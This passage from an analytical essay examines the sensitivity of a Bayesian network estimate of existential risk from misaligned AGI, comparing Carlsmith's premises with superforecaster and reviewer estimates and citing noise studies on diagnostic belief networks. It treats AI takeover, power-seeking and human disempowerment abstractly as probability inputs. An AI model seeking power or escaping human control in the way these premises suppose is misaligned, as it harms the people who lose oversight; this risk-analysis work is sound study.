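| Build feasible | 2.43 × 0.1416 = 0.343 | 0.118 |
| Viable design | 2.43 × 0.1416 = 0.343 | 0.118 |
| System blindness | 0.94 × 0.1416 = 0.132 | 0.018 |
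| Four entries for goals and control | 0.107 to 0.120 each | 0.052 |
| Two entries for incentive | 0.170 and 0.085 | 0.036 |
| Two entries for catastrophe | 0.119 and 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Two entries for a build | 0.077 and 0.024 | 0.006 |
| One entry for power | 0.079 | 0.006 |

The squares add up to about 1.76, and the square root of that is 1.33 points. Susceptibility accounts for 1.246 of the 1.76, or 71%. All the 5- and 10-point bands in the tables together account for 0.12, or 7%.

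The 1.33 is slightly larger than Pilditch's 1.25, mainly because his simulation appears to redraw negative values, which narrows the effective band on susceptibility to about 12 points. With that adjustment, susceptibility's share falls to roughly 60%, still more than everything else combined.

Knowing every table entry exactly would shrink the band around the risk only from 1.33 to 1.28 points, while knowing susceptibility exactly would shrink it to 0.72. Raising every table entry by a full band at once (except power, already at 100%) gives a risk of 2.8%, and raising susceptibility alone by one band gives 2.7%. So arguing over whether an entry should carry 5 points or 10 is mostly a waste of time, at least in this network.

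### The zero that outranks the table

The variance split covers only numbers with a band, which excludes all 43 zeros, but Birnbaum importance can be computed for them too. The zero for power without a susceptible system has an importance of 6.31 points, because raising it to 100% would make susceptibility irrelevant and lift the risk from 1.58% to 7.88%. It is the second most influential number in the network, almost four times as influential as any table entry with a band.

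A 5% leak in that cell raises the central risk estimate by a fifth, to 1.89%, as calculated earlier, while the existing table bands leave it unchanged. A 5-point band around the leak would also add 0.10 to the sum of squares, nearly as much as all the existing bands together.

Other zeros matter much less. Pilditch assigns zero probability to catastrophe if a misaligned AGI remains under human control, though people might still follow its advice into disaster. Changing that zero to 10% when the AGI has the necessary power and people have an incentive to deploy it adds only 0.12 points to the risk, compared with 0.63 points for a 10% leak in the power table.

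Most of the effort to improve this model should therefore go to susceptibility and the zero beside it, which amount to one question about how an AGI could gain power. The next priority is how Pilditch reuses Carlsmith's numbers, since two alternative readings of them give 2.4% and 2.9%.

### Noisy numbers in diagnostic networks

Experiments on medical belief networks seem to support the view that rough probabilities are good enough. In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables. The paper dates from 1996 and went online in 2013. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, a journal article by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, describes the experiments more fully.

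They added the noise to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 100%. At the lowest noise level, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so an 80% could become 98% or 29%. At the highest level, the factor is 1,000. They tested noise separately on the links between diseases and symptoms, on the leaks and on the starting probabilities of the diseases, in 273 networks and 291,200 runs. They measured the average probability that a network assigned to the correct diagnosis, which fell surprisingly little for such extreme noise. Noise in the links did the most harm.

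In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue that differences in sensitivity found with this kind of noise may be valid only while the noisy values form a single peak. All three noise levels in the 1996 experiments are too high to meet this condition, because most of the noisy values pile up near 0 and 100%.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013), a 1991 paper later posted online, tested a network that diagnoses 63 diseases of the lymph system. The first study in the paper added noise directly to every probability, including zeros. Without noise, the network diagnosed 98.3% of 60 classic cases correctly. Noise of half a percentage point cut that to 90.0%, and noise of 2.5 points cut it to 78.0%.

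They then repeated the test, leaving every 0% and 100% unchanged and adding less noise near both ends of the scale. With noise of about 2.5 points in the middle of the scale, the network still got 96.3% right. Near zero, a change of half a point can multiply a probability many times over, which probably hurt the results in the first study.

Ng and Abramson call their treatment of the zeros in the first study a mistake because a zero expresses certainty. That criticism is fair for structural zeros, but the first study is more informative for empirical zeros because it shows what happens when supposed certainties are slightly wrong.

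Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, explain mathematically why diagnosis can tolerate noise. They prove that the slope of any answer from a network, with respect to a yes-or-no variable's probability, can be no larger than:

answer × (1 − answer) / (input × (1 − input))

Small changes in the inputs barely move the answer when it is close to 0 or 100%, as it usually is in diagnostic networks with plenty of evidence. But when an input is itself close to 0 or 100%, a small change in it can move the answer a great deal. In one example, people are leaving a building but nobody sees smoke, and the network gives a 50% probability that somebody tampered with the alarm. Raising the starting probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises that 50% to 65%.

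Pilditch's result looks robust by this measure because a risk of 1.58% is also close to 0, but the measure counts percentage points. For a rare and terrible event, the factor by which the risk changes matters more. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a diagnosis stays the same when its probability falls from 99% to 98%.

A second result from Chan and Darwiche does apply to rare events. Changing the probability of one yes-or-no variable can't change the odds of the answer by a larger factor than it changes the odds of that variable. For example, raising susceptibility from 20% to 30% multiplies its odds by 1.71 and the odds of catastrophe by 1.51. An error in one probability therefore has a limited effect on the answer, unless that probability was set to zero. Raising it from zero to any positive value changes its odds by an infinite factor, so the result no longer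 limits how much the answer can change.

Forecasts lack the later evidence that corrects a bad number in a diagnosis, and Henrion and colleagues warn that prediction may be more sensitive to wrong numbers than diagnosis is. The test patients in their 1996 experiments were generated from the network itself, so its structure was correct by design, and adding noise to its probabilities tested only the effect of errors in those probabilities.

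Their broader conclusion is that getting the variables and relationships right matters more than getting precise numbers. This applies at least as strongly to AI risk models, which is a reason to check gates and zeros before bands.

### Superforecasters and reviewers on Carlsmith's premises

Disagreement among informed people is another guide to which premises matter. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform. The figures below are the medians of their last forecasts, from May 2023. The last column shows the range of probabilities from twelve other reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

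| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the product | Share of the gap | Range among reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 | −6% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 | −4% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 | −12% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | ÷ 2.6 | 30% | 10% to 95% |
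| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | ÷ 8 | 65% | under 1% to 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | ÷ 2.4 | 27% | 50% to 98% |

The range leaves out Soares, who merged some of the premises, and one reviewer's answer of under 0.1% for premise 6, which the reviewer may have misread.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.21%, about 25 times below Carlsmith's 5.1%. Each premise's share of the gap is calculated from the logarithm of its factor, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. A negative share means the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about that premise. They gave the first three premises twice the chance he did of all holding (42% against 21%). But if those three do hold, they gave the last three a 0.5% chance of all holding, against his 25%.

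Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether people would recover from an AI failure. Lowering premise 5 alone from 40% to 5% reduces Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 0.64%. Evidence that alignment is harder than expected would barely narrow the gap, because the superforecasters already give that premise a higher probability than he does.

Premise 6 accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Carlsmith regards it as largely an ethical question about how bad it would be for AI systems to hold power permanently, and more forecasting skill doesn't obviously help answer that. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for this premise, their product would be 0.5%.

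The superforecasters gave an overall probability of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures can differ because the median for each premise can come from a different person. Some forecasters may also have failed to condition on the earlier premises. The survey included a question about this problem, the multiple-stage fallacy, so they had a chance to notice it.

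Good Judgment also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070. The answer was 6%. This isn't directly comparable to Pilditch's 5.32% for a catastrophe given a build, because Pilditch's figure stops at 2070. Nor is it comparable to Good Judgment's own 1%, which also stops at 2070 and doesn't assume that AGI exists. Good Judgment put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the combined probability of AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe by 2200 is 2.4%.

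The other reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of about 2.75%. Thorstad's estimate is so much lower than the rest mostly because he assigned probabilities of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5.

Two people can reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both ended up at 2%. Wallace gave 10% to premise 1, on whether the systems Carlsmith describes are possible and affordable, and 95% to premise 4, on serious damage. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% to premise 1 and 10% to premise 4. If premise 1 became certain, Wallace's numbers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's about 2.5%. How much a premise matters depends on a person's other numbers, so there is no single list of the premises that matter most.

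### When early premises come true

Pilditch set feasibility and design at 65% each in October 2022, and in the amended version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* he already thought the feasibility figure was probably too low. The table shows the network recalculated by hand with both inputs raised and everything else unchanged.

| Feasibility and design, each | Probability of a build | Risk by 2070 | Risk given a build | Points of risk added by ten more points on susceptibility |
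|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 32.2% | 1.58% | 4.9% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 61.7% | 3.02% | 4.9% | 1.51 |
| 100% | 76.2% | 3.73% | 4.9% | 1.87 |

Certainty about the first two inputs raises the risk by a factor of only about 2.4, because the remaining premises still have to hold. It also makes those premises more important. The Birnbaum importance of susceptibility rises from 7.9 to 18.7 points, and its share of the first-order variance from 71% to about 80%. A reader who is sure that AGI is coming and puts susceptibility at 30% gets a risk of 5.6%.

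In Pilditch's model, susceptibility, opacity and system blindness rise with the calendar date, so they are lower if AGI arrives early. If feasibility and design reach 100% when those three are at half their 2070 values, the risk at that point is 0.94%. This is lower than his original estimate for 2070, although AGI is far more likely.

That would make sense if susceptibility depended only on how much infrastructure people had connected by a given year, but it probably also depends on how capable the AGI is. Anyone who updates feasibility and design therefore has to decide whether to change the other three inputs too, because Pilditch's network has no arrows between its inputs.
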